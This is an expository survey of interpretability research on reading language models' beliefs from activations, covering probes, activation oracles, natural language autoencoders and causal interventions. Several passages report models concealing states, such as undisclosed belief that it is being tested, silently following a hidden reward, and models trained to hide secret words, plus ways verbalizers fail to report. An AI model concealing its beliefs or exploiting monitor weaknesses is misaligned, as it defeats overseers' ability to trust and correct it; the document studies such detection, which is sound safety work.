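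A model's mistakes help separate what it believes from what is true. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) examines whether models retract wrong answers. Probes for belief did not reliably separate right answers from wrong ones as the model produced them, but they predicted which answers it would retract. Models tended to stand by a wrong answer when the probe indicated that they believed it, and steering them towards disbelief made them more likely to check the answer. A probe that detected only truth would have separated right answers from wrong ones without predicting retractions, so these probes were apparently detecting something closer to belief.

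Uniformity is the most debatable of the four. A model could track truth with one direction for geography and another for medicine, and it would be strange to deny that it had beliefs just because they were inconvenient to read. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that such a model would have beliefs in some sense. They defend uniformity on practical grounds, because it would let an observer apply a probe to a subject where nobody knows the answers. They also cite some weak evidence against uniformity from Marks and Tegmark, who found that the direction for truth seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities.

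To test whether a model uses a representation, a researcher might tell the model that it is raining and offer it an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If pushing its representation of "umbrellas keep people dry" towards "false" makes it choose the newspaper instead of the umbrella, this is evidence that the model was using that representation. The test is harder when nobody knows the model's goals, because a deceptive model benefits from true beliefs as much as an honest one does but uses them quite differently.

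Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model partly because they doubt that its behaviour can reveal stable beliefs. For example, they point out that a model can't collect its winnings from a bet and might not want them. That worry now looks overstated, because the most capable models in Smolin and Wilder's experiment treated hypothetical bets much like equivalent decisions. But the experiment left open whether anything inside the model corresponds to the number inferred from its behaviour, and the four criteria remain useful for that question.

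In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied all four criteria. They trained linear probes, with controls, on whole-layer activations and on the outputs of individual attention heads, the parallel units that carry out attention within a layer. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed their later behavior, which is evidence of use. Coherence was moderate. When the training data covered diverse subjects, the probes' directions for truth were consistent across subjects.

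This is a considerable improvement on 2023, and the results for individual heads were particularly encouraging. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) also reports that probes on head outputs consistently beat probes on layer activations, whether trained on 4, 8 or 12 datasets. For anyone explaining a particular answer, the main weakness is that the probes are only moderately coherent. A probe may give a sensible reading for "the patient has kidney disease" and a different one for a paraphrase. It's then unclear which reading to report as the model's belief.

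Success with diverse training data also only partly rules out impostors. A direction that works for cities, animals and medicine can't be specific to any one of those topics, but it could represent "widely accepted" as easily as "true".

In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) studied how preceding sentences affect a probe's output, and concluded that directions for belief are sensitive to context. Some of this sensitivity is desirable, since a record that mentions dialysis should raise the probe's reading for "the patient has kidney disease". But a probe tested only on isolated sentences may behave differently at the end of a long medical record, so anyone who plans to use it on records should test it on them first.

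### What a forecaster's activations reveal

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) used probes to study confidence, which is closer to a degree of belief than to a verdict of true or false. Their main model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, reads news articles and answers questions about future events. It writes out its reasoning, then gives an answer and a probability that the answer is right. The researchers trained a probe on the model's activations to predict whether each answer would turn out to be right.

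They compared the probe with the stated probability using expected calibration error. This sorts forecasts into groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual success in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

If a model gave half its forecasts with 90% confidence and was right on 70% of them, and gave the other half with 30% confidence and was right on 30%, its calibration error would be 0.10. On 3,020 real forecasts, the error was 0.093 for the stated probability and 0.044 for the probe. The model was badly overconfident at high probabilities. When it gave a probability of about 0.93, it was right 70% of the time.

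For this model, the evidence doesn't support Sarfati and colleagues' conclusion that this overconfidence is mostly a failure of self-report, with the activations containing a better estimate than the one the model states. The model's training rewarded good forecasts, so known outcomes shaped its stated probabilities as well as the probe. But the researchers fitted the probe afterwards, to the finished model's record of right and wrong answers, so the probe could learn to correct the model's overconfidence without finding a better estimate inside it. Similarly, if it rains on only 70% of the days when a weather forecaster says "90%", a table that converts 90% to 70% will correct her forecasts without showing that she privately believed 70%.

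Ranking is a better test because a conversion table that keeps the forecasts in order can't improve their ranking. The probe did no better than the stated probability on this test. Given one right and one wrong forecast, the probe's number was higher for the right one 75.6% of the time, and the stated probability was higher for the right one 75.8% of the time.

The case is stronger for another model, GLM-4.5-Air, whose activations did contain information that its stated confidence left out. The probe ranked forecasts correctly 78.3% of the time, compared with 69.1% for the stated probability, and it kept an advantage after Sarfati and colleagues removed the runs in which the reasoning had already mentioned a probability. For a smaller related model, GLM-4.7-Flash, the calibration error fell from 0.287 to 0.054, but the probe's advantage in ranking was no longer statistically clear after a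 similar check.

Even a probe that ranks well may not be reading a belief. Eternis-Forecaster 8B was right at least 86% of the time when the articles contained the answer, and at most 33% of the time when they didn't. A probe could therefore predict success quite well just by detecting whether the answer was in the articles.

Sarfati and colleagues also removed articles one at a time to see what influenced the forecasts. In 460 cases, this moved the stated probability by more than 0.05. In 107 of them (23%), the written reasoning changed no more than it would between repeated runs of the same prompt. In 78.5% of those 107 cases, the probe's output still moved in the same direction as the stated probability. Across all their changes to the prompts, including some that added a fake article, the size of the probe's shift had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the size of the forecast's shift. The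 correlation was 0.22 for changes in the reasoning text, which were measured only on the removals.

So the activations can show the influence of evidence even when the reasoning shows no sign of it. But each stated probability was an average over only three runs, so some of the 460 shifts may be noise. If the probe read those same runs, a run that happened to come out more confident would probably have moved both the stated probability and the probe's reading together. The model was far more open about the fake articles, adopting the misleading evidence without mentioning it on only 12 of 489 questions.

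The last result concerns whether the model has an estimate before it starts to write. Sarfati and colleagues made a larger, 32-billion-parameter version of the forecaster answer at once by inserting an empty block of reasoning. Its immediate answer matched its most common answer with full reasoning on 67% of questions, and on 56 to 64% of questions from other sources. Its average confidence on each question was nearly the same either way, with a rank correlation of 0.90 on the main test set. Full reasoning raised accuracy on that set by only 1.9 percentage points. In the smaller model, a probe at the end of the prompt ranked forecasts about as well as one that also read the reasoning.

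"Largely settled" therefore describes the confidence accurately but slightly overstates how settled the answers were. On a third of the questions, the reasoning changed the answer, though seldom to a better one. This fits with Smolin and Wilder's finding that a model's probability for a given case depends partly on which reasoning it happens to write. The forecaster's average confidence on each question was stable, but single runs could still vary around that average. This suggests that the clinic should read the activations both at the end of the patient's record and after the reasoning. If the two readings differ, the clinic should report in the explanation that the reasoning changed the belief.

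### Whose belief the probe has found

Suppose the patient's record mentions that his daughter is sure his kidneys are fine. To answer questions about her, the model has to represent what she believes, and a carelessly built probe might pick up her opinion instead of the model's. Farquhar and colleagues expect that future unsupervised methods will also have difficulty distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

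*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) describes an experiment that separates the two. It used stories in which a character may miss an important event. For example, a nurse might put a chart in a drawer and leave, and a colleague might then move it to a shelf. The nurse would think "The chart is in the drawer" is true, while a spectator who saw everything would think it is false. The researchers gave the model Mistral-7B stories paired with statements like this one and trained linear probes on each of its attention heads, with separate labels for the character's belief and the spectator's.

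Probes could read the spectator's belief from many heads across most layers. For the character's belief, probes on most heads did no better than a baseline, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* also reports that steering the heads along the directions the probes had found greatly changed the model's answers to questions about belief, while random directions made almost no difference. So the model represented the two viewpoints separately, at least in some heads, and used them to answer.

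The spectator knows only what is true *in the story*, and the model needn't believe that the nurse or the chart exists. The spectator's belief may therefore not be the model's own, although the title calls it that. A medical record is different, because the model is supposed to treat it as a report about a real person. A probe trained on stories can't show whether the model does.

What a probe can show also depends on which part of the activation it reads. *Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot* reports that three models store a value such as "drawer" in much the same part of the activation whether the question is about reality or a character's belief. Copying that part from a run with one kind of question into a run with the other moved the answer 87 to 95% of the way to the copied value. Another part of the activation selected which viewpoint the model used.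 A probe on the shared part could therefore read "drawer" correctly without showing whether the chart was in the drawer or the nurse only thought it was.

*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (2026) reports a similar separation of functions in Qwen2.5-14B. Most heads that responded when a character's belief differed from reality were in layers 29 to 35, while most that responded to a change in the answer were in layers 36 to 46.

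### Logging beliefs and goals over time

A truth probe gives one reading for one claim. Chalmers proposes a more ambitious method called thought logging. A thought logging system would take in the computational facts about a model, perhaps with facts about its surroundings, and produce a running list of what the model believes, wants and supposes. A full list could be infinite, since anyone who believes a claim arguably also believes every "or" statement that includes it. Chalmers suggests limiting the log to attitudes that are active at the time, or to the most significant ones. In the example of the invented patient, part of the log might look like this:

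| Entry | Attitude | Content | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Judgement | The patient has chronic kidney disease | 0.6 |
| 2 | Goal | Avoid missing a case of the disease | |
| 3 | Judgement | A test would show whether he has it | 0.95 |
| 4 | Action | Recommend the test | |

Chalmers would ideally add reason logging, which links an attitude to the earlier attitudes that helped produce it, and mechanism logging, which identifies the parts of the model that produced it. Together, these would give the clinic most of the explanation it wants. It could see whether the patient's age led to entry 1 or the model simply had the goal of testing old people.

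Current probes are far from this. Most obviously, someone has to choose each claim in advance, so a probe for kidney disease will never reveal that the model has also concluded the patient is lying about his drinking. Probes also need labeled examples. Researchers can get these in a board game, where they know whether a black piece is on a given square, but labels are much harder to get in realistic cases.

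Goals are even harder to read than beliefs, because nobody has a list of a model's true goals on which to train a probe. A probe that detects "missing a case" also wouldn't show whether the model wanted to avoid missing one, expected to miss one, or was only considering the possibility. Once someone has found a representation, steering can help show what it does, but it doesn't supply the labels needed to train a probe for goals.

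Feng and colleagues have made some progress on the first problem by using the structure of claims. In their method, which Chalmers discusses, one probe detects names in the activations, another detects countries, and a "binding" probe identifies which name goes with which country. The method can then produce claims such as "Greg lives in Italy" from a passage about several people, without a separate probe for each combination. But the researchers still have to list the names, countries and relations beforehand, so the method can only recombine items on that list.

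## Turning activations into sentences

A probe can detect only what someone trained it to detect. Several newer tools instead describe an activation in words, so they can reveal something nobody thought to look for. But a description can be wrong in many more ways than a probe's score between 0 and 1, and it's easy to mistake a fluent description for a true one.

### Lists of words

The simplest of these tools is the logit lens, which dates from 2020. It takes an activation from a middle layer and converts it into token scores with the step the model normally applies after its last layer. The scores show roughly what the model would write next if it stopped at that middle layer. This works badly in early layers because the conversion only fits the last layer's representations.

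*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces a correction, the Jacobian lens. For each layer, researchers calculate how a small change to the activation $x_l$ would change the final-layer activations at the same position and every later one. They average the results over many positions in 1,000 prompts to get a matrix $J_l$, then apply the model's usual conversion, $W_U$:

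$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t' \ge t,\,\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial x_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial x_{l,t}}\right], \qquad \text{scores} = W_U\,\text{norm}(J_l\,x_l)$$

The highest-scoring tokens are the words this activation tends to make the model write, now or later. When researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lists of these tokens included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

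The Jacobian lens only covers concepts that fit in a single token, and its word lists are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that they converge towards the model's output in the last few layers. The lists also have no grammar, so the clinic couldn't tell from "kidney", "disease" and "old" whether the model had judged the invented patient ill.

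Patchscopes, a method from 2024, produces output closer to a sentence. A researcher copies an activation from one run of the model into a second run with a different prompt, such as "The name of the city is", and lets the model continue the text. The model in the second run is a verbalizer, a language model that describes a model's activations in words. It needs no training if both runs use the same model.

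### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a verbalizer trained to answer questions about activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua et al., 2025) built on an earlier method for training such models and found that more varied training data made the oracles better at unfamiliar tasks. The training set had about a million examples, each pairing saved activations with a desired output.

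The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question. At each placeholder, the researcher adds the target model's activation $x$ to the oracle's own activation $r$:

$$\tilde r = r + s\,\lVert r\rVert\,\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert}$$

The strength $s$ is usually 1. The formula rescales $x$ to the length of $r$, so the oracle receives only the direction of the target's activation.

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on a version of the game Taboo. The target model was trained to give hints about a secret word, such as "tree", without ever writing it, and the oracle was asked for the word. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) repeated this test with 20 secret words and four oracles. Answering freely, the oracles named the right word 22 to 43% of the time. Without the activations, their input would be the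 same for all 20 words, so they couldn't have been right more than 5% of the time.

The question put to an oracle can also suggest the answer. An oracle asked whether the target model believes a patient is ill may use the question to make a sensible guess about what a model would believe.

### Natural language autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., Anthropic, May 2026) introduces a method based on the autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a code and then rebuilds the input from the code. Here the input is an activation and the code is a short piece of English. The method needs neither a question nor a labelled answer.

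The method uses two modified copies of the target model. The verbalizer, $V$, gets a fixed prompt in which the activation takes the place of one token, and writes four or five short passages describing it. The reconstructor, $R$, is a copy that stops at the layer the activation came from. It reads the description, and a learned transformation turns its own activation at the last token into an estimate of the original. Training both copies minimizes the average squared distance between the original and the estimate:

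$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - R(z)\rVert^2, \qquad z \sim V(x)$$

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares this loss with the loss from always guessing the average activation $\bar x$:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar x\rVert^2}$$

Suppose there were only two activations, each with two numbers, so that the average is (0.5, 0.5).

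| Activation | Reconstruction | Squared error | Squared distance from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| (0, 1) | (0.4, 0.8) | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Mean of both | | 0.14 | 0.50 |

The FVE is 1 − 0.14/0.50, or 0.72. Perfect reconstructions would give 1, and guessing (0.5, 0.5) both times would give 0.

Training can't start from plain copies of the target model, because the verbalizer has never received an activation as input and would write nonsense. So Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They trained both copies on these descriptions, which brought the FVE to about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbalizer for descriptions that led to good reconstructions, while the reconstructor learned to rebuild activations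 from them more accurately. The finished autoencoders reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

The loss doesn't require the text to be readable, or even to be about the activation. The text stays readable because the verbalizer starts with supervised training and is then penalized for drifting too far from where that training left it. In the supervised training, it learned to describe a model's thoughts from another model's guesses about them.

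Even an FVE of 0.8 leaves a fifth of the variation unexplained. The model's verdict on one patient might account for only a tiny part of the activation. The description could then omit the verdict or get it wrong and still score almost as well.

### What the descriptions revealed and invented

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a couplet's first line, which ended in "grab it". At the line break, before the model had written the second line, the verbalizer's description repeatedly mentioned rabbits. The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference between the two results. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings.

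The steering worked only about half the time, and some completions were garbled. Replacing the activation outright with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning. So the description captured something that influenced the rhyme, but probably not the whole plan.

In another case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions referred to that language long before the model used it, and hardly ever to other foreign languages. One of the prompts mentioned vodka, but references to Russian began before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated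 the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. It's hard to think of a question they could have asked an oracle that would have led to the same discovery.

The descriptions also contain many false details. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that a description for the rabbit couplet included a quotation about "wearing my white jacket" that appears nowhere in the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims about a text's general theme were more often right than claims about details. The overall rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

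In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced false claims by adding a short final training stage in which a judge model rewarded true statements about the text and penalized false ones. When they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. The judge could only check claims about the text, so the drop in false claims doesn't show that claims about the model's reasoning became more accurate.

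### Identifying an activation without explaining it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object that good reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to pick out the activation, not that the description is right about what the activation does.

Suppose the verbalizer writes this about the invented patient: "Medical record of an elderly man with high blood pressure; the model is concluding that he probably has kidney disease." The part before the semicolon identifies the activation and may be all the reconstructor needs. If so, deleting the rest would not change the score, and replacing it with "the model is concluding that he is too old to treat" might change it very little. Šekrst and Geld accept that such a clause can affect the reconstruction, but the score depends on how close the reconstruction is to the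 original activation, and a false clause may bring it as close as a true one would.

Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, had already reported a result that supports this. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the descriptions could be used to pick the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the training worked, not that the descriptions were good. Simple probes classified the same activations more accurately.

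Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also deleted claims from descriptions one at a time. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones. But among the false claims, deleting those related to the text hurt more than deleting unrelated ones, as one would expect if the score rewards closeness to the text rather than truth. All the claims were about the text, so the experiment didn't test claims about what the model was doing with it.

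Šekrst and Geld are right about what the score measures, but their objection affects some parts of a belief explanation more than others. If activations differ between patients the model judges ill and patients it judges healthy, and the reconstructor has learned that difference, then a description with the wrong verdict should reconstruct slightly worse. Training therefore pushes the verbalizer, perhaps very weakly, to get the verdict right. It pushes much less toward describing the verdict's later effects correctly, because those occur in later layers and the reconstructor only has to match the layer being described. So a description is better evidence that the model held a belief than evidence that the belief produced the answer.

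Even the verdict might be misleading, because the verbalizer and reconstructor learn together and could come to share a private meaning for a phrase. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly. That is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording. But if the pair used "the model thinks he is ill" for any record of an old man, the reconstructor would do just as well with the French translation. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) compares the score from a reconstructor trained alongside the verbalizer with the score from an independent one, which should make shared private meanings easier to detect.

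### What the corroboration leaves open

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the descriptions to generate hypotheses, and don't treat the reconstruction score as proof. They checked each of their own case studies by another method. In one, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before the calculator responded. The researchers found the same thing by tracing how internal features influenced the answer.

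In their most careful check, they looked for cases where Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but didn't say so. They sampled 50 tokens from each response, had a grader look for signs of this belief in the descriptions, and counted the response if even one description showed it. More than 5% of responses were counted on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced suspicion. Anthropic reports rates of 26% for a popular set of coding problems and under 1% for real conversations with users who had allowed their data to be used.

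The measure also moved as expected when they changed the conditions. It rose when they steered the model towards representations of being tested and fell when they steered the model away from them. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged on each of the eleven evaluations they tried.

Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing "this prompt looks artificial" or "this has the format of a benchmark" would have passed the same checks. Their reply is convincing for the realism edits and the comparison with real conversations, but less so for the steering, because the researchers took the steering direction from a prompt that said outright that the model was being tested. Still, that direction might represent the topic of testing rather than the belief that a test is happening.

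Fraser-Taliente and colleagues came closest to testing a belief, using a toy experiment. A user asked for an odd number, but a formula in the system prompt rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. They edited the description of the model's activations to say that even numbers were "penalized" and turned the edit into a steering direction. Steering with it made the model give odd numbers much more often. The edit didn't mention odd numbers as an answer to give, so it can't have worked just by promoting a word. They concluded that the description had captured the model's belief about the reward.

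Šekrst and Geld point out that the edit may have acted like an extra line in the prompt saying that even numbers are penalized. In that case the activation might encode a belief, a copy of the instructions or a disposition towards certain answers, and the experiment doesn't show which. The behaviour also varied with small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reliably reproduce it with the public version of the model.

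Šekrst and Geld also argue that the advice to verify descriptions fails where people most need it, because nobody knows the true beliefs of a deceptive model in real use. That seems too pessimistic. A researcher can edit a description and steer a real model without knowing what it believes, as Šekrst and Geld recommend. The result would show what the state does, though not whether to call it a belief.

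### Whose knowledge the sentence contains

A verbalizer is a language model with its own knowledge, so a correct description may not come from the target's activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Patchscopes and on the trained method that activation oracles were developed from. It began with the kind of question earlier work had used to show that verbalizers succeed, such as which currency a country uses. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, the trained verbalizer got 64% right and Patchscopes got 38%. Llama also got 64% when it read the original text without any activations.

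Li and colleagues then taught a target model about invented people with invented attributes, such as a favourite food. The target learned these facts, but both verbalizers scored zero at reading them from its activations. With more realistic names, the trained verbalizer identified the person's country 72% of the time when names and countries matched stereotypically, and 3% when the researchers had shuffled them. It was apparently inferring the country from the name.

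They also reversed the arrangement, so that the verbalizer had information about the invented people and the target didn't. The trained verbalizer answered 12 to 45% of the questions correctly, depending on the attribute. Li and colleagues argue that a faithful verbalizer would have scored zero. This is a little too strict, because each attribute had at most ten possible values, and a verbalizer with the list could guess some answers correctly. But most of the scores were well above 10%.

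Despite these results, verbalizers can still read the target in some cases. In the Taboo tests, the secret word is missing from the text, so the oracle can only get it from the target. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina et al., 2026) used an autoencoder to describe the difference between the activations of a Taboo model and those of the original model it came from, and recovered the secret word for most of the models tested. Subtracting the original model's activations should remove much of what the text alone contributes.

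Bazzani and Mossing had a small model, Qwen3-8B, judge the age of a blogger, the period of a book and the native language of an essay writer, either from the text itself or from descriptions of the model's own activations. It did better with the descriptions for almost every wording of the questions. The activations evidently held information that the model couldn't report when asked. But a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did better still from the text alone, so this advantage may be of little use to someone who has access to a stronger model.

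Another of their findings is more worrying for explaining answers. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a misleading mark beside a wrong option, and tried to tell from the descriptions whether the mark had caused a wrong answer. Performance improved early in training and then levelled off, and none of their changes to the method helped much. They cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which several methods of reading activations, including these autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. On mathematics problems and book periods, longer training made the descriptions less informative while reconstruction kept improving.

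### Silence and stated confidence

It is risky for the clinic to conclude that a model doesn't hold a belief because an oracle doesn't mention it. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) show why in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*. They trained oracles on activations from Taboo models, expecting each oracle to specialize in its own model's secret word. For models that gave hints freely, an ordinary oracle named the word 94% of the time, oracles trained on a model with a different secret named it 71% of the time, and an oracle trained on a model with the same secret named it only 35% of the time.

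A probe on the oracle's own activations could still detect the secret word well above chance, and undoing the oracle's training in a few middle layers made it more likely to give the right answer. The oracle had learned not to report a concept that was present throughout its training. The effect was much weaker for models trained to refuse all requests for the secret, and these models were harder for every oracle to read.

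An oracle's stated confidence doesn't help either. Torrielli and colleagues asked their four oracles to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. One wrote "100" almost every time, and another was more confident on average when it was wrong. When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the right answer had the higher rating 40 to 53% of the time, depending on the oracle and counting ties as half, which is about chance.

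Two other methods worked much better. Asking the same question 20 times and taking the share of answers that agreed ranked the right answer higher 72 to 89% of the time. Scoring each of the 20 possible words directly, instead of letting the oracle write freely, did so 92 to 96% of the time. It also raised accuracy to between 53 and 65%, largely because free answers were often generic words such as "secret" or "password". But this method always picks a word from the list, so a clinic that offers only "ill" and "healthy" won't find out if the model hasn't formed a view.

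### Whether a model is its own best reader

A model might be better than other models at describing its own activations. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls this privileged access and tests it by training several models to explain the same target model. The target stays fixed, and each explainer is either a separately trained copy of it or a different model, so no model is quite explaining itself.

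In one task, the target answered a multiple-choice question that came with a hint, and the explainer predicted whether removing the hint would change the answer, and to what. With Qwen3-8B as the target, a trained copy of Qwen3-8B was exactly right 83.4% of the time and a trained Llama 3.1 8B was right 58.1% of the time. Without the training, Qwen3-8B was right 8.9% of the time. In another task, the explainer predicted the effect of replacing some of the target's activations, and the trained copy scored 64.0% and the trained Llama 54.1%.

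On a third task, describing what a direction in Llama 3.1 8B's activations responds to, the copy of that 8-billion-parameter model beat a related model with 70 billion parameters, especially on whole activations. But Llama 3 8B, a similar model with different weights, did about as well as the copy. The advantage therefore seems to come from having similar activations rather than from being the same model.

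A trained copy can also do well on the hint task without any insight into how the target used the hint, because it can predict the target's answer without the hint by generating its own. This still makes it useful as a predictor. These results favour building a verbalizer from the target model or a close relative, but its sentences still need to be checked, particularly since the explainers learned from the output of existing interpretability methods and may have learned those methods' mistakes.

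### Before relying on a sentence

Suppose a verbalizer produces this description for the clinic: "Elderly man, diabetic, high blood pressure; the model is concluding that he probably has kidney disease." The invented patient's blood sugar was normal, so the clinic can see that "diabetic" is false. It should make several checks before using the conclusion about kidney disease in an explanation.

- Compare every claim about the record with the record, and report how many are false. Šekrst and Geld suggest treating this rate as the least error to expect in claims about the model's reasoning, which nobody can check so easily. They would also print the two kinds of claim in separate fields.
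- Read the descriptions at neighbouring tokens and other layers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims which recurred across tokens were more likely to be true. The choice of layer can matter enormously: one of the oracles that Torrielli and colleagues tested had an accuracy of 41% at one depth and 6% at another.
- Give the verbalizer's underlying model the record without any activations, and ask what a model would conclude. If it writes much the same sentence, the verbalizer may simply have guessed.
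- Try the verbalizer on cases where the answer is known, including models with a planted belief. If it misses beliefs that are there, its silence about this patient means little.
- Ask an oracle the question many times, in different words, and ignore any confidence it states. Where the possible answers are known, score them directly and include "undecided".
- Change "probably has kidney disease" to "probably has healthy kidneys", reconstruct both versions, and steer the model with the difference. If the two reconstructions are the same, the score never supported that clause. If they differ but steering doesn't change the recommendation, the clinic has no evidence that the belief produced it.

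## Showing that a belief produced the answer

Even if a probe and a verbalizer agree that the model judged the invented patient ill, his age might have produced the recommendation separately, through a tendency to recommend tests for old people. The judgement and the recommendation would then be correlated across thousands of patients without either causing the other.

### Changing one state and nothing else

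To test whether a belief produced the answer, a researcher can intervene on the model's activations. The researcher runs the model twice on the patient's record, once as usual and once with the activations edited partway through so that they represent the patient as healthy. Everything before the edit is the same in both runs, so if the answers consistently differ, the edit must be responsible.

The researcher should decide beforehand what the belief explanation predicts. Suppose a missed case is twice as bad as a needless test. Under the earlier formula for the kidney question, lowering the model's degree of belief $z$ from 0.6 to 0.15 then reduces the rate of recommending the test from 96% to 4%. If the edit lowers $z$ that far but the rate drops only to 60%, something other than the belief must be supporting the recommendation.

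A large enough change to the activations can disrupt almost any answer, so the researcher also tries random noise of the same size and an equally large edit to something that shouldn't matter, such as the patient's occupation. If noise alone brings the rate down to 10%, the drop to 4% is almost no evidence about belief.

An edit that fails to change the answer is harder to interpret than one that succeeds, because it might have missed a second copy of the judgement at another layer or position, or the model might have a backup route to the same answer. When the model writes out its reasoning, an edit can also change the answer indirectly, by changing that reasoning. To rule this out, the researcher can force the model to reproduce its original reasoning word for word while the activations differ.

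### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known intervention of this kind. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". The model might have worked out that the state was Texas and then recalled its capital, or it might have memorized the answer from similar sentences.

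They looked for the intermediate step with an attribution graph, a diagram of what influenced what inside the model on one prompt. Most of its nodes are features, units that are active on few inputs and often correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas. The arrow from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active the source is and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection on that prompt. A feature's total input is the sum of its incoming arrows. Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activity of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", while a feature for naming capitals has an activity of 3 and a connection of 0.4. They contribute 2 and 1.2, so Texas supplies a little over 60% of the input.

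Real graphs are too large to read, so Lindsey and colleagues removed the weakest parts and grouped similar features by hand. In the simplified graph, "Dallas" activates "Texas", and the word "capital" activates a group they labelled "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" both activate "say Austin".

The graph was still only a hypothesis, so the researchers tested it by suppressing each group in turn in Haiku itself. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model continue with something that wasn't a capital.

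In the most telling test, they ran the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to find the features for California. They then suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas sentence and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". A clumsy edit could easily have stopped the model from answering "Austin", but it would have been very unlikely to produce the capital of California.

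Other researchers have found the same step in many similar questions. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), an automated search recovered the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 questions. Suppressing it made the right answer less likely, and doubling its activity made the right answer more likely, even when the model had originally been wrong.

Some of the features in these graphs hardly affect the answer. *ADAG* (2026) gives results for steering every group of features on the Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B. Steering a group labelled "western state capitals" left "Austin" with a probability of 96.5%. Steering one labelled "capital city first token" made the model answer "Texas" with a probability of 93.4%. When a group labelled "Dallas Texas" was steered, "Austin" remained the most likely answer at 52.7%, followed by "Oklahoma" (perhaps the start of "Oklahoma City") at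 22.1%. A reader couldn't have told from the labels alone which of these groups the answer depended on.

The position of the edit matters too. *MicroLens* (2026) repeats the swap in Gemma-3-4B, another small model. At the word "Dallas", changing Texas to California produced "Sacramento". Elsewhere, the same change made the model name a state instead of its capital. There the edit seems to have changed what the model was about to write, without the step from the state to its capital.

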